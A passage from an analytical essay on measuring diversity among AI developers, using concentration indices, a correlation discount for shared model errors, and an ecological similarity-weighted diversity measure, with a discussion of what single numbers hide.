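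Shares based on releases count a lab that releases ten variants of a model in a year ten times as much as a lab that releases one, however good the single model is. Shares of use on OpenRouter are closer to what customers choose, but they cover only one platform and leave out people who open ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of OpenRouter use in July 2026 and American developers 33 per cent, which gives a country index of roughly 5,450. The two kinds of share agree at least on the country index.

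### Discounting for shared mistakes

None of those figures considers whether developers resemble each other. Suppose n models answer the same question, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that they always err together. Averaging the answers then reduces error only as much as this number of unrelated models would:

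n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it:

| Correlation ρ | 6 labs | 14 labs | 100 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two higher correlations come from experiments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine frontier models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on questions that 100 people had also answered. The nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, which in this formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. Kim and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.65 when models rated job applicants' résumés.

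At correlations like these, a fifteenth lab would add almost nothing to the reliability of a joint verdict. Making two existing labs less alike would help more. But the result covers only shared failures on particular tasks. Even if two labs' models misread the same sentence, one lab may agree to a general's request for a weapon and the other refuse.

### A measure borrowed from ecology

Real developers differ in both size and similarity, and ecologists have a formula that handles both. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that standard indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. In its simplest version, their alternative is

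D = 1 ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of species i and j, and Zᵢⱼ is their similarity, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The double sum is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. If different species have nothing in common, D becomes 1 ÷ Σs². If all n species are equally common and every pair has similarity ρ, it becomes n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The two earlier formulas are thus special cases of this one.

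The hard part is choosing the similarities. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book on such measures, suggests listing traits and using the proportion that match between two species. For two AI developers, we could use the proportion of the five rules that put them in the same group. Microsoft and OpenAI share a group under four rules, so their similarity is 0.8. Google and Meta share only a government, so theirs is 0.2. Mistral's similarity to every other developer is 0.

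The five columns contain 0, 4, 30, 56 and 72 matches, or 162 in all, counting each pair twice, once in each order. Dividing by the five rules gives 32.4. Each developer's similarity of 1 with itself adds 14, for a total of 46.4. With equal shares, D is 14² ÷ 46.4, or about 4.2, which means the fourteen developers are about as diverse by this standard as four developers with nothing in common.

The figure of 4.2 depends on weighting the five rules equally, which is hard to defend for any particular purpose. Without the state column, for example, it rises to 5.4.

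Similarity scores can also avoid chaining, because they don't require sorting developers into groups. If only the eight direct lineage ties count, Anthropic and OpenAI have a similarity of 0, even though each has a similarity of 1 with DeepSeek. The effective number for lineage is then 196 ÷ 30, or about 6.5, instead of 2.8.

However, this version of D doesn't show which lab depends more on the other. Suppose Birch can't survive without Alder, but Alder would be barely affected by losing Birch. Scoring Birch's dependence as 1 and Alder's as 0 gives an effective number of 1.33. Two labs that each have a dependence of 0.5 also get 1.33, but a regulator would want to treat the two cases very differently.

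### Whether one number hides too much

Leinster and Cobbold advise against relying on one statistic. Their full formula has a setting that controls how much rare species count, and they recommend plotting the result for every setting. In the OpenRouter figures, for example, the same month's market has about a dozen developers if every one counts equally, 8.7 if size matters, and 5.3 if only the largest developer's 19 per cent share matters (1 ÷ 0.19).

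A single discount can also fail badly in the rare cases that matter most. In the earlier example, each Chinese lab has an even chance of refusing a dangerous request unless Beijing orders them all to comply, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The correlation between any two labs is then about 0.09. With 100 such labs, the discount formula gives an effective number of ten, which sounds safe. But the chance that nobody refuses is still 10 per cent, about the same as for four independent labs with the same individual odds. The formula describes how errors average out, so it understates the risk from an order that applies to every lab.

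Economists have a related complaint about the concentration index. *Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that concentration alone doesn't measure market power, since a market can become more concentrated because the best company is winning. It also cites warnings that drawing the market's boundary differently can reverse the trend in concentration.

A number with a published rule is useful for tracking change, even when its level is debatable. The country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, while the developer index stayed near 500. The 2026 figure is shaky, but the 2025 counts already put the country index above 4,000. Someone who followed only the developer index would have missed this rise, which is a reason to publish several numbers together.

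Even a stated rule can produce a misleading trend, so its groupings need to be public too. At the start of 2024, the supplier rule would have put OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, leaving 11 groups among the same 14 names (with xAI in SpaceX's place). By late 2026 it gives nine. In between, OpenAI got out of its exclusive contract and Anthropic added suppliers. Each lab became harder for one company to shut down, but an outage or a price rise at Amazon or Microsoft became more likely to affect both. Someone who saw only the counts could mistake the fall for a simple loss of independence, but anyone with the two lists of groups could work out what had changed.
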